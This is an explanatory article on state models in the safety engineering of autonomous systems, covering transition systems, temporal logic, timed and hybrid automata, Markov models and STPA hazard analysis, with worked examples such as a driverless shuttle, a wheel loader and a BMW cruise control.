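# State models and dynamic behaviour in the safety engineering of autonomous systems

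## What is a state model, and what does it tell a safety engineer?

A state model describes a system as a set of conditions, or states, it can be in and the rules for moving between them. A traffic light, for example, has a state for each colour and a rule for each change of colour. Safety engineers build state models of trains, aircraft and spacecraft, as well as autonomous systems, meaning vehicles, robots and software agents that choose their own actions. They want to know whether the system can reach a state where someone could be harmed and, if so, how.

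Most mathematical work on the safety of autonomous robots starts from a state model. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that apply formal methods, which are mathematically rigorous ways of specifying and checking a design, to mobile robots. Of these, 117 described the robot with a state-transition model. The next most common choice was differential equations, used in 12 papers.

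State models also run inside the vehicles. A self-driving car has a behavioural planner, the software that decides whether to stay in lane or proceed through an intersection. Engineers typically write it as a state machine, a state model that runs as a program. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) reports that a naive planner can have fewer than five states, but that after engineers have patched it for the unusual cases found in testing, it may become three interacting machines with more than 20 states each, which hardly anyone can analyse or debug. Even with only 20 states each, three machines have 8,000 joint states to consider.

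Engineers use these models in three ways. They predict behaviour by working out from the design which states the system could get into. They constrain behaviour by running a program beside the system that compares its actions with the model and blocks the dangerous ones. They also offer the results as evidence when they have to persuade a regulator or a customer that the system is safe enough. This evidence is only as good as the model, because the analysis examines the model and not the product. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008), the standard textbook, lists this among the weaknesses of model checking.

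### A shuttle with eight states

A *state* is everything one must know about a system and its surroundings at a given moment to work out what can happen next. A shuttle's state therefore excludes the colour of its paint but includes a start command waiting in the control computer, even though no passenger can see the command.

A *transition* is a step from one state to another, which an action, an event or the passing of time brings about. Many transitions have a *guard*, a condition that must hold before the system may take them. A *trace* is one possible run of the system, written as a sequence of states and transitions, and a *reachable state* is one that some trace from a starting state arrives at. (Usage varies. Baier and Katoen call the run itself an execution and keep "trace" for the sequence of facts that hold along it.)

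Take a driverless shuttle about which only three things matter. It is either stopped or moving, its door is either closed or open, and a start command either is or is not pending. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The shuttle begins stopped, with the door closed and no start pending, and five actions can change its state:

| Action | Guard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Request start | Stopped, door closed, no start pending | A start is pending |
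| Depart | Stopped, start pending | The shuttle is moving; no start is pending |
| Open door | Stopped, door closed | The door is open |
| Close door | Door open | The door is closed |
| Stop | Moving | The shuttle is stopped |

Anything a row doesn't mention stays the same. The door conditions on opening and closing, and the motion condition on stopping, only rule out actions that would change nothing.

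A *hazardous state* is one that can lead to harm if the surroundings are unfavourable. Two of the shuttle's eight states are hazardous. In both, the shuttle is moving with its door open, either with a start pending or without. The guards appear to be designed to prevent this, since the door opens only when the shuttle has stopped and a start request needs a closed door. Can any trace from the starting state still reach either hazardous state?

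A reader can work that out by hand, but models of realistic size need a systematic search. Later sections cover that search, along with richer models that include how long the door takes to close, how fast the shuttle goes and how often a sensor fails.

### The model as a mathematical object

Mathematicians write the same thing as a *transition system*, a tuple

TS = (S, I, Act, →, AP, L)

with these parts:

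- S is the set of states. The shuttle has eight.
- I ⊆ S is the set of starting states, here just one.
- Act is the set of actions, here the five in the table.
- → ⊆ S × Act × S is the transition relation, a set of triples (state, action, next state).
- AP is a set of atomic propositions, simple facts that are true or false in a state. For the shuttle: *moving*, *open*, *pending*.
- L : S → 2^AP is the labelling function, which gives for each state the facts that are true in it. The label of the starting state is the empty set.

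There are 8 × 5 × 8 = 320 conceivable triples for the shuttle, and its transition relation contains 13 of them. The guards do not appear in the tuple because they were already used to decide which triples belong to the relation. Katoen (2019) describes this conversion in *Model Checking*, a lecture course at RWTH Aachen. The engineer writes a compact description in which each edge carries a guard, an action and the action's effect on the variables. Unfolding it produces one state for every combination of a place in the program and a set of values for the variables, and one transition wherever a guard holds.

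Unfolding can also produce a very large number of states. One of Katoen's example programs has ten locations, three yes-or-no variables and five variables that each hold a digit, so it has up to 10 × 2³ × 10⁵ = 8,000,000 states (his slide gives 800,000, which is missing a zero). Adding an array of 50 bits multiplies that maximum by 2⁵⁰.

When several transitions leave a state, the tuple does not specify which comes next. A stopped shuttle with its door closed and no start pending may receive a start request or open its door, and the model assigns no likelihood to either. Computer scientists call this *nondeterminism*. Modellers use it deliberately to represent unpredictable passenger choices, components that run in parallel and may act in either order, and design decisions that engineers have not yet made. An analysis that covers every option remains valid whichever one occurs.

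### Requirements: bad things and good things

An *invariant* is a condition that is true in every reachable state. The shuttle's designers hope that "the shuttle is never moving with the door open" is an invariant, and they can test this by checking each reachable state.

To check some requirements, an engineer has to look at earlier states as well as the current one. Baier and Katoen give the example of a cash machine that must not hand over money until the customer has entered a correct PIN. When the notes come out, the machine's state may hold no record of what the customer typed, so the engineer has to look back along the trace. The rule is still a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens, and a finite trace can show that it has been broken. Every invariant is a safety property, but the PIN rule shows that not every safety property is an invariant. An engineer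 can often turn such a rule into an invariant by adding a variable that records the relevant event. The shuttle's pending start is a record of this kind.

A shuttle that never moves satisfies its safety requirement. Engineers therefore add *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens, such as the shuttle departing or the door opening for a passenger who requests it. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction between safety and liveness in a 1977 paper, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave a formal definition of liveness. It treats a property as a set of infinite runs. For a safety property, every run outside the set has a finite beginning with no continuation in the set. For a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation in the set. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a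 liveness property. For example, "The door stays closed until the shuttle stops at a platform, and it does stop at one" combines a safety property before the comma with a liveness property after it.

An engineer can use a vehicle's log to prove that the vehicle broke a safety property, but no log, however long, can be used to prove that it broke a liveness property, because the required event might have happened after the recording ended. "The brakes eventually engage" is a liveness property, so it allows any finite delay before braking. Adding a deadline, say half a second, turns it into a safety property, because half a second without braking is a finite trace that breaks it.

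Liveness also depends on assumptions that safety doesn't need. In one trace of the shuttle model, the door opens and closes forever and nobody requests a start, so the shuttle never departs. Engineers who find this trace unrealistic add a *fairness* assumption, which excludes runs where an action is possible infinitely often but happens only finitely often. Under that assumption the shuttle does eventually depart, but mathematics cannot establish whether the assumption holds for real passengers.

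*Temporal logic* expresses such requirements by adding operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. The shuttle's invariant becomes □¬(*moving* ∧ *open*), and "a pending start always leads to movement" becomes □(*pending* ⇒ ◇*moving*). Software can read such a formula in only one way, whereas an English sentence usually leaves room for interpretation.

### Where the models came from

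State models go back to the finite automaton of the 1940s and 1950s, a machine with a finite number of states that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. Transition systems describe systems that keep interacting with their surroundings and are not supposed to finish, so they do not accept or reject input and may have infinitely many states. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic as a language for specifying programs. In the early 1980s, Clarke and Emerson and, independently, Queille and Sifakis invented *model checking*, which automatically checks all the behaviours of a model against a requirement.

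The diagrams engineers use have a separate origin, in work on a fighter aircraft. In 1983 Israel Aircraft Industries asked the mathematician David Harel for urgent help with the Lavi. Communication between the aircraft's designers and their subcontractors had broken down, according to the Weizmann Institute's *State of the Chart*. Harel began consulting there one day a week, as he recalls in *Statecharts in the Making* (2009). That work led to statecharts, a graphical language in which states can contain other states and the diagram itself defines the system's behaviour.

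### Why the order of events matters

Most safety engineers still use fault trees, which their field adopted long before state models. The analyst starts from a total failure or an accident, works backwards to the component failures that could cause it, and joins them with AND and OR gates. The result is a list of *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of component failures that are enough to cause that total failure or accident.

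A combination of failures doesn't specify their order, but sometimes the order decides the outcome. Mahmud (2012), in *Dynamic Model-based Safety Analysis*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hull, illustrates this with a small backup system. Component A does the work, B stands by, and a sensor S switches B on when A's output fails. The fault tree produces three minimal cut sets: loss of the input, failure of A and B, and failure of A and S. The third causes the system to fail only if S fails before A, because nothing then switches B on. If A fails first, S has already switched B on before failing, and B keeps working. A state model distinguishes the two sequences because they pass through different states.

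Here the fault tree is merely pessimistic. Mahmud points out that the opposite error, missing a fatal sequence, is the dangerous one, and another of his examples shows how easily it could arise. Three components A, B and C share a single spare, and the system fails if it loses C, or if it loses both A and B. If A fails first and takes the spare, a later failure of C brings the system down. If C fails first and takes the spare, the system survives a later failure of A because B is still working. An analyst who records the two failures as an unordered pair will therefore be wrong about one of these cases, whether the pair is marked as fatal or harmless.

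Accidents can also happen when every component is working, and these are hard to express as a combination of failures. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle with a planner that draws the path, a safety system that brakes hard when the vehicle strays from the path and gets too close to an obstacle, and a controller that limits how fast the steering can turn at low speed, to protect the mechanism. The vehicle pulls out into traffic with a tight turn ahead and a concrete barrier beyond it. The steering limit keeps it from following the turn, so it drifts towards the barrier and the safety system brakes. The steering limit is even stricter at the lower speed, and the vehicle can end up stuttering in the middle of the intersection. No component has failed; the danger comes from how the features respond to each other, and transitions record those responses. The shuttle example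 is similar, since none of its five actions is a fault.

Extended fault trees can represent some dynamic behaviour. Dynamic fault trees add a priority-AND gate, whose output is true only if its inputs fail in a given order, and Mahmud's method converts state machines into fault trees with temporal gates. To calculate with dynamic fault trees, however, analysts usually translate them into Markov models, which are state models with failure rates on the transitions. The number of states in these models grows exponentially with the number of components.

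That growth is one reason engineers still use plain fault trees. A fault tree is quick to compute, and an engineer can draw one when the design is still a few boxes on a page, whereas a state model needs a more mature and detailed description of the system's behaviour. *Integrated Application of Compositional and Behavioural Safety Analysis* (Sharvia, 2011), another Hull thesis, uses the two in sequence. Fault trees come first, while the design is cheap to change. Their minimal cut sets then become the events that move a state machine from normal to degraded and failed states, and a model checker tests that machine against the safety requirements. Sharvia tried the method on a brake-by-wire system for cars and on an aircraft wheel brake, and used the results to revise both designs.

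## How are time, motion and chance put into the transitions?

The shuttle's transitions specify the order of events but leave out time, motion and chance. Engineers have a kind of state model for each of these. Each addition makes some questions impossible to settle by exact analysis, so engineers don't use the richest model for everything.

### Nesting and parallel parts

Statecharts, the diagrams that came out of the Lavi project, mainly add structure to ordinary state diagrams. *Statecharts* (Harel, 1987) gives a rule from the cockpit as an example: in any airborne state, pulling the yellow handle ejects the seat. An ordinary state diagram needs a separate arrow for this from every airborne state. In a statechart, the engineer draws a box around all the airborne states and one arrow from its edge, so the engineer can't forget the arrow for one of them.

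A statechart can also divide a box into parts that are all active at once. Suppose a vehicle has ten components, each of which is off, starting, working or failed. The statechart needs 40 small boxes, but the vehicle can be in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. An eleventh component would add four boxes and multiply the combinations by four. The engineer does not have to draw the combinations, but an analysis tool may still have to check them.

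A guard in one part can refer to the state of another, and a transition can broadcast an event that sets off transitions elsewhere at the same instant. Harel tried the notation on his own digital wristwatch, working out its statechart by pressing the buttons. If the user holds down two particular buttons while setting the month, the watch ends up showing the time, one month ahead, with the beeper sounding and the light on. This happens because three parallel parts each react as designed to the same two presses. A vehicle's safety analysis has to look for such combinations, which the diagram implies but does not show explicitly.

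Harel's notation treats broadcast events as instantaneous, although messages on a vehicle's network take time. The notation does have timeouts and limits on how long a system may stay in a state. To work out what many such limits allow in combination, an engineer needs a model that includes elapsed time in the state.

### Clocks

*A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) defines a *timed automaton* as a finite state model with a finite set of clocks, all running at the same rate. A transition can reset clocks to zero, and its guard can compare a clock with a constant. Formally, each transition is a tuple (s, s′, a, λ, δ), which leads from s to s′ on event a, resets the clocks in λ and has the guard δ.

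In later versions, such as the one that Bouyer, Larsen and colleagues survey, a state can also have a *mode invariant*, a condition on the clocks that must stay true while the system is in that state. Mode invariants differ from the invariants of the previous section, which hold in every reachable state. The system must leave a state before its mode invariant becomes false, whereas a guard only limits when the system may leave.

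Suppose the shuttle's door takes between two and four seconds to close. The controller has no door sensor and departs w seconds after sending the close command. The command resets a clock x and puts the door into the state Closing, whose mode invariant is x ≤ 4. The transition from Closing to Closed has the guard x ≥ 2, and departure has the guard x = w. If w is 3, there is a trace in which the shuttle leaves after 3 seconds and the door shuts after 3.7, so the shuttle moves with its door partly open. If w is 5, no such trace exists, because the door has to be shut within 4 seconds. A model without clocks has the same transitions for both values of w, so it can't be used to distinguish the safe design from the dangerous one.

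The state now includes the reading of every clock. Readings are real numbers, so there are infinitely many states, but Alur and Dill showed that software can still cover them all by sorting the readings into finitely many *regions*. They first scale the constants in the guards to whole numbers. Two sets of readings are then in the same region if they agree on the whole-number part of each reading, which clocks read an exact whole number, and the order of the fractional parts. The first two determine which guards currently hold, and the third determines which clock will reach its next whole number first. Once a clock has passed the largest constant in its guards, its exact reading no longer matters.

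For the shuttle's single clock with w = 5 there are 12 regions, namely the six values from 0 to 5, the five gaps between them and everything above 5. Alur and Dill's example with two clocks, whose largest constants are 2 and 1, has 28. Their upper bound for n clocks with largest constants c₁, …, cₙ is

n! · 2ⁿ · (2c₁ + 2) · … · (2cₙ + 2)

which comes to about 2.3 × 10²⁰ for ten clocks with constants of 5. The method always terminates, but perhaps not within anyone's patience.

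Counting time in ticks instead of real numbers is accurate for some digital circuits. For physical processes, the engineer has to choose the tick length in advance, and the model loses whatever happens between two ticks. Alur and Dill construct an automaton in which each delay must be shorter than the one before, for example 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 seconds. It has infinitely many runs in real-valued time but none in ticks, however short the tick.

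The region method does not work for some modest extensions to timed automata. If guards may add two clock readings, for example, no algorithm can analyse every automaton. Even without extensions, no algorithm can decide in general whether all the runs of one timed automaton are also runs of another. An algorithm can decide this when the second automaton is deterministic, meaning that its state, its clock readings and the next event allow only one move. An engineer who writes a requirement as a timed automaton should therefore make it deterministic.

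The clocks in a timed automaton measure only time, so it can represent a falling speed or a shrinking gap only as a duration calculated beforehand.

### Continuous change

*Hybrid automata* let each state have its own laws of motion. Henzinger, in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, defines one by these parts:

- a finite set of real-valued variables, such as distance and speed;
- a finite set of *modes*, and switches that lead from one mode to another;
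- for each mode, an initial condition, a flow condition and a mode invariant. The flow condition is an equation or inequality for the rates at which the variables change;
- for each switch, a jump condition, which combines a guard on the values before the switch with a reset that gives the values after it;
- a set of events, through which automata running side by side take switches together.

His first example is a thermostat. With the heater off, the temperature x falls at the rate 0.1x. The heater may come on once x is below 19 degrees (the guard), and it must come on by the time x falls to 18, because the mode invariant is x ≥ 18.

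Suppose a vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle. Let d be the gap in metres, v the speed and t a clock measuring the time since the controller's last decision. The controller decides once every T seconds, and the brakes reduce the speed at a constant rate b. A dot over a variable marks its rate of change.

| Mode | Flow | Mode invariant | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | ḋ = −v, v̇ = 0, ṫ = 1 | t ≤ T | At t = T: if d > m, reset t to 0 and stay in Drive; if d ≤ m, go to Brake |
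| Brake | ḋ = −v, v̇ = −b, ṫ = 1 | v ≥ 0 | None |

The designer has to choose a margin m that covers both the distance the vehicle travels before the controller's next decision and the distance it then needs to stop. At speed v and braking rate b, m should therefore be at least vT + v²/(2b). If v = 10 m/s, b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, the two distances are 5 and 10 metres, so m should be at least 15 metres. If m were only 10 metres, the controller would drive on at a gap of 11 metres and have 6 metres left at its next decision. Even if it braked then, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at √(100 − 2 · 5 · 6) ≈ 6.3 m/s. A later section shows how to prove the bound on m for every speed and braking rate at once.

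The model in the table lets no more time pass once v reaches zero in Brake, because the speed would then become negative and break the mode invariant. Henzinger calls an automaton *nonzeno* if it can never prevent time from going on forever, so this one is not nonzeno. The flaw does no harm here, since the vehicle has already stopped, but an automaton that blocks time before the dangerous moment will pass any safety check. Adding a third mode, Stopped, fixes the model.

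Flow conditions can also be ranges, so a model can be analysed using the limits on a train's speed without knowing the actual speed. Henzinger describes a train that approaches a level crossing at 40 to 50 metres per second, sends a signal when it is 1,000 metres away and may then slow to 30 metres per second. The controller orders the gate down within u seconds of the signal, and the gate turns through 90 degrees at 9 degrees per second. The gate must be fully down when the train is within 10 metres of the crossing. At its fastest, the train covers the 990 metres to that point in 19.8 seconds, and the gate takes 10 seconds to close, so any u below 9.8 seconds is safe.

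Whether software can answer such questions automatically depends on the form of the equations, and Henzinger classifies hybrid automata on this basis. A timed automaton is the special case in which every variable has rate 1. *Rectangular automata* let each rate vary within a fixed range, like the rate of a clock that drifts, and software can still decide which of their modes are reachable. No algorithm can do this for all hybrid automata. A small change may move a model between classes. The gate controller is outside the rectangular class while u is unknown, but it becomes a timed automaton with one clock once the engineer fixes u at 5 seconds.

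The braking model isn't rectangular, because the rate of d depends on v. An engineer can approximate it by letting the gap shrink at any rate between 0 and 10 m/s and using a clock to limit braking to v/b = 2 seconds. Every run of the original model is also a run of this simpler one, so if the vehicle never collides in the simpler model, it never collides in the original. The approximation is conservative, requiring 20 metres for a braking manoeuvre that needs 10.

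Writing the automaton can be the hard part. *Survey of modeling, analysis and control of hybrid systems* warns that the guards, mode invariants and resets of a real physical system can be very complicated. A hybrid automaton in Henzinger's form also gives no probabilities, so a model that allows a train to travel at 50 m/s cannot specify that this speed is rare.

### Chance

A *Markov chain* replaces the list of possible next states with probabilities. For each state s, it gives every state s′ a probability P(s, s′) of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1.

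Take an automated vehicle that has lost a sensor and is trying to stop safely. In each step it reaches a safe stop with probability 0.90, remains degraded with probability 0.09 and reaches a hazardous state with probability 0.01. Let x be the probability that it ever reaches the hazardous state. It can get there directly, or remain degraded and then face the same odds again:

x = 0.01 + 0.09x, so x = 0.01 / 0.91 ≈ 0.011.

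If one trip in 1,000 enters the degraded state, the risk is 0.001 × 0.011, or about 1.1 in 100,000 trips.

The second term of the equation assumes that a vehicle that has been degraded for one step is at no greater risk than one that has just become degraded. Suppose instead that the hazard probability rises to 0.10 from the second step on, with a matching fall in the probability of a safe stop. The engineer then needs a second degraded state, because transition probabilities in a Markov chain depend only on the present state, and any relevant history has to be included in it. The risk from the second degraded state is 0.10 / 0.91 ≈ 0.11, and the total becomes 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.11 ≈ 0.020, nearly double the original.

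Time steps of equal length suit a controller that runs in cycles. For hardware that can fail at any moment, engineers more often use continuous-time Markov chains, whose transitions have rates instead of probabilities. A component that fails at a constant rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour survives 1,000 hours with probability e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) connects both kinds of chain with safety integrity levels, the bands of acceptable failure probability or failure rate that underlie many safety standards. An early study in the survey checked two contrasting airbag designs against the relevant standards and identified the causes of the violations.

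The arithmetic is usually more reliable than the probabilities fed into it. Mahmud points out that an engineer may have no failure data early in a design, and can then analyse which sequences of faults are fatal but not how likely they are. When data are limited, an *uncertain Markov model* can use ranges instead of exact probabilities. For example, if the hazard probability per step is between 0.005 and 0.02, and the chance of remaining degraded stays at 0.09, x is between 0.0055 and 0.022. Engineers can also estimate the probabilities from logs of a running system, and a later section describes attempts to do this for agents built on language models.

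### Choices, and who makes them

A Markov chain has no room for decisions. In a *Markov decision process* an agent picks an action in each state, and the action determines the probabilities. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, write it as

M = (S, s̄, A, δ, AP, L)

where S, AP and L are the states, atomic propositions and labels of an ordinary transition system, s̄ is the starting state and A is the set of actions. The function δ gives, for a state and an action available in it, a probability distribution over next states. In one of their examples a robot on a small grid chooses to go east. It moves east with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

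A rule for choosing actions, which may depend on everything that has happened so far, is a *policy*. Once somebody fixes the policy, every choice is gone and each event has a definite probability. Before that, "the probability of a hazard" has no single value. It has a maximum and a minimum over all policies σ:

P_max = sup_σ P^σ(hazard) and P_min = inf_σ P^σ(hazard).

The degraded vehicle can now take one of two actions. "Stop at once" has the probabilities used above. "Drive on slowly to a lay-by" brings it to a safe stop with probability 0.300 per step, leaves it degraded with probability 0.694 and leads to the hazard with probability 0.006. Driving on has the lower risk per step but the higher total risk, because the vehicle is exposed for longer. A vehicle that always drives on reaches the hazard with probability 0.006 / 0.306 ≈ 0.0196, compared with 0.0110 for one that always stops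 at once.

PRISM, a widely used model checker for probabilistic systems, can find the worst case by *value iteration*. It starts from x = 0 and repeatedly replaces x with the larger of the two actions' results:

x ← max(0.01 + 0.09x, 0.006 + 0.694x).

This gives 0.0100, 0.0129, 0.0150 and so on, approaching 0.0196. With min in place of max, the values approach 0.0110. A policy that mixes actions or counts steps can't produce a probability outside this range, because the highest and lowest probabilities of ever reaching a given state are always achieved by policies that ignore the past and don't randomise.

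Suppose the requirement is a hazard probability of at most 0.015. *Verification* fails because not all policies meet the requirement, but *synthesis*, which needs only one policy that does, gives "stop at once".

Whether to use the maximum or minimum probability of failure depends on who makes the choices left open in the model. If an unchecked planner or other road users make them, the maximum is the appropriate figure. The minimum is justified only when the engineer can install the policy that achieves it. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016) shows how easily this assumption gets into a result. It models a person at home as a Markov chain and leaves a domestic robot's choices open, which together make a Markov decision process. PRISM then computes the maximum probability of success, which is reached only if the robot always takes the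 best available option. A robot with ordinary software may do worse.

Kwiatkowska and her co-authors use stochastic games when the robot and the people around it both make choices, because neither a plain maximum nor a plain minimum fits. In these games, different players control different choices and may compete or cooperate.

### When the agent can't see the state

The policies so far could depend on the true state, but a real vehicle has only its sensor readings. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the policy can depend only on the agent's history of observations and actions.

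A vehicle that cannot identify its fault can face a much higher risk than one that can. Suppose a vehicle has either a brake fault or a steering fault, with equal probability, and cannot tell which. With a brake fault, stopping in the lane leads to a hazard with probability 0.20, and coasting onto the shoulder does so with probability 0.01. With a steering fault, these probabilities are swapped. If the vehicle knew its fault, it would choose the safer action and the risk would be 0.01. Without that knowledge, either action carries a risk of ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.105.

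An engineer who analyses the vehicle as if its fault were directly observable will therefore report a minimum risk of 0.01, which no real controller can achieve. The fully observed model's maximum of 0.20, which comes from a policy that deliberately picks the wrong action each time, is still a safe upper bound for the real vehicle, because any policy that relies on observations alone is also a policy of the fully observed model. Ignoring the limits of the sensors thus overstates the worst-case risk and understates the best-case risk.

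To do better, the agent has to keep a *belief*, a probability for each state it might be in, and update it with every observation. It may help to use a step for a test, such as touching the brakes gently to see whether they respond. But even a model with two hidden states has infinitely many possible beliefs. When there is no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can find the exact best policy for every such model, so tools approximate it.

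### A wheel loader in two layers

One kind of model rarely suits all of a machine's behaviour. *Automatic Model Generation and Scalable Verification for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gu, 2020), a thesis at Mälardalen University, deals with a driverless wheel loader from Volvo Construction Equipment. The loader digs stone from a pile, takes it to a crusher, carries the crushed stone to a second crusher and drives off to recharge when its battery is low. It must meet deadlines, and people and other machines may cross its path. Gu splits the problem into two layers, one for mission planning and one for vehicle motion.

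Only the order of the tasks, their durations and the known obstacles matter for the mission. Gu represents the quarry as a grid and the loader as a set of timed automata, and uses the model checker UPPAAL to examine every behaviour. UPPAAL explored 590,326 states in 37 seconds to confirm that the loader always completes its round trip between the pile and the crusher in time.

The exhaustive check also exposed a fault in the collision-avoidance algorithm, which treats obstacles as if they repelled the loader and its planned path as if it attracted it. When two vehicles meet head-on along the same line, the repulsion drives them both back. It weakens as they separate, until the attraction of the path exceeds it and they approach again. They repeat this cycle forever without colliding or arriving. Someone watching a test of a few minutes could easily mistake this liveness failure for caution.

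A grid can't show how a heavy vehicle swerves. For the motion layer, Gu, Marinescu and colleagues, in *Towards a Two-layer Framework for Verifying Autonomous Vehicles*, use hybrid automata in which the loader is idle, accelerating, moving at constant speed or decelerating. Its position (x, y) and heading θ follow

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = ω

where ω is the rate of turning. Most questions about hybrid automata are undecidable, so the exhaustive search has to go. In its place they use *statistical model checking*, which runs the model many times with random choices and estimates a probability from the results. The loader had to cross a map with five fixed obstacles, two moving ones and a third moving obstacle that appeared without warning. The probability of avoiding a collision came out between 0.9026 and 1, with 95% confidence, from 36 runs.

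That is weaker evidence than it may sound. The lower end equals 0.025^(1/36), which is what the standard formula gives when all 36 runs succeed, so the loader evidently never collided. Yet 36 successes are still compatible with a collision in almost one run in ten. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,700 runs without a collision. The probability also describes the model rather than the quarry, because where the designers gave only a range for a delay, the tool assumed by default that every value in it was equally likely. The simulations were more useful for exposing weaknesses in the avoidance algorithm. Gu reports several situations in which it could let a collision happen, and others in which it sends the loader round in circles when it could have stopped.

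The two layers depend on each other. If an unexpected obstacle forces the loader far from its path, the planner has to produce a new plan, and the motion layer has to check that plan too. But separating the layers keeps the continuous equations out of the planning problem, which is already hard. With one vehicle, 100 places to visit and 100 tasks, Gu's planner found a plan in 14 seconds. With four vehicles but only three places and three tasks, it took 5.6 hours, and with five vehicles it ran out of memory.

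## Which states are hazardous, and where can the system retreat to?

The shuttle's hazardous states, those in which it moves with its door open, were easy to identify. A real car has far more variables, and a proof that it never reaches certain states is of little use if hazardous ones are left out. Engineers identify the hazardous states by *hazard analysis*, which starts from the harm they want to prevent and works back to the conditions and commands that could cause it. The analysis also provides guards for the model, but guards can't stop a sensor from failing at 100 km/h, so the model also needs states the vehicle can retreat to when something goes wrong.

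### From a loss to a guard

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, treats safety as a problem of control. Its analysts ask which commands would be dangerous and under what circumstances, whether or not any component has failed. Abdulkhaleq (2017), in *A System-Theoretic Safety Engineering Approach for Software-Intensive Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, applied the method to a BMW cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead and can stop and restart in traffic. One thread of that analysis goes like this:

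| Step | What the analyst identifies | In the BMW study |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An unacceptable outcome | The car hits a vehicle ahead in its lane |
| Hazard | A condition that can lead to the loss | The car accelerates unintentionally when the vehicle ahead is too close |
| Control structure | The controllers, their commands and their feedback | The cruise controller sends acceleration and deceleration signals and receives sensor data |
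| Unsafe control action | A command that causes a hazard in a certain context | The controller sends an acceleration signal when a slowing vehicle ahead is too close |
| Constraint | A rule against the unsafe control action | The controller must not send an acceleration signal when a slowing vehicle ahead is too close |

To find unsafe control actions, the analyst considers four ways each command could go wrong. The controller might fail to send the command when safety requires it, send it when doing so is dangerous, send it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too short or too long a time. Some combinations are harmless, such as the cruise control failing to accelerate on a clear road. The BMW study found 21 unsafe control actions for the two signals and listed 123 causes, such as a radar fault that makes the controller misjudge the gap.

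Software can't check whether a vehicle is "too close" until somebody defines the phrase in terms of variables. STPA takes these from the controller's *process model*, its internal picture of the car and the traffic. Six variables affect the two signals: the controller's own state (Stop, Standby, Accelerate, Cruise or Decelerate), the car's speed, the time gap to the vehicle ahead, the two pedals, and a variable that combines conditions such as an unfastened seat belt, which prevent the cruise control from operating. The analyst goes through combinations of their values and marks the hazardous ones. In one of these, the car is standing in a traffic jam and the gap is zero. The constraint then becomes a formula in temporal logic:

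□((state = Stop ∧ gap = 0 ∧ speed unknown ∧ brake not pressed ∧ accelerator not pressed ∧ preventer off) ⇒ ¬accelerate)

The simplest guard that enforces the formula lets the controller move from Stop to Accelerate only if the gap is greater than zero. This guard is stricter than the formula because it also blocks acceleration when the speed is known.

### What the checks at BMW and Continental covered

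The six variables have 1,200 combinations of values. To reduce the analyst's work, Abdulkhaleq's software selected 30 combinations, which were meant to include every pair of values at least once. Such a selection can miss a hazard that depends on three values. State, speed and time gap alone have 5 × 6 × 5 = 150 combinations, of which the selection can include at most 30. The analysis produced 86 detailed constraints and a formula for each.

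Abdulkhaleq then drew a statechart of the controller with nine states and 20 transitions, took the guards from the constraints, and ran the model checker NuSMV on it. Five of the 86 formulas failed. He used the counterexamples to correct the chart, after which all 86 held. This shows that the chart is consistent with the constraints, but it is little evidence about BMW's software, because the chart came from the hazard analysis and not from the code.

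Road tests provided more direct but limited evidence about the car. The method generated 180 safety-related test cases, and the team had the time and equipment to run 20 of them, on a German motorway. The car passed 18. One of the other two required a traffic jam in which the vehicle ahead stopped for only a second or two, which the testers could not arrange. In the other, the car slowed down too gently after the driver pressed the cruise-control button. The thesis's pilot study, a cruise control for a Lego robot, did check a model of the program code, and the model checker SPIN found that the radar unit didn't always supply data to the controller in cruise mode.

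Abdulkhaleq analysed the architecture of a fully automated vehicle at Continental and identified 176 hazards. Only five were defects in an individual electronic control unit, while 47 concerned control, 34 concerned the vehicle's model of its surroundings and 30 concerned its decisions. This supports Leveson's view that a list of component failures is a poor place to look for hazards. The study produced 129 formulas but reports no model check. Continental's engineers used the results to assess their design.

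The Continental formulas also show how a constraint can be mistranslated. One constraint forbids acceleration on a snowy two-way road when the vehicle has no map and has detected an obstacle. The printed formula has the same conditions, except that the vehicle has detected nothing. A model checker would have tested this formula correctly, but the result would not have shown whether the vehicle obeys the constraint when it detects an obstacle.

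### When the hazard is already there

A guard prevents the controller from creating a hazard, but hazards can also come from outside, as when a truck pulls out in front of the car. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) therefore adds a state machine for what happens between a hazard and a loss. It defines a hazardous state as one with a nonzero probability of leading to a loss, and a loss state as one in which the accident has happened. Almost every state of a moving car is hazardous by this definition, so in practice the paper compares the risk with a threshold.

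Their machine has six states. The car starts in normal driving and moves to risk evaluation when it detects an obstacle. If the risk is high, it enters an imminent-collision state, in which it has to choose a manoeuvre, and then a state in which it carries out that manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre succeeds, the car returns to normal driving. If there is a timeout or an error, it enters a failed-mitigation state and then the post-incident response, in which it switches on its hazard lights and alerts the emergency services.

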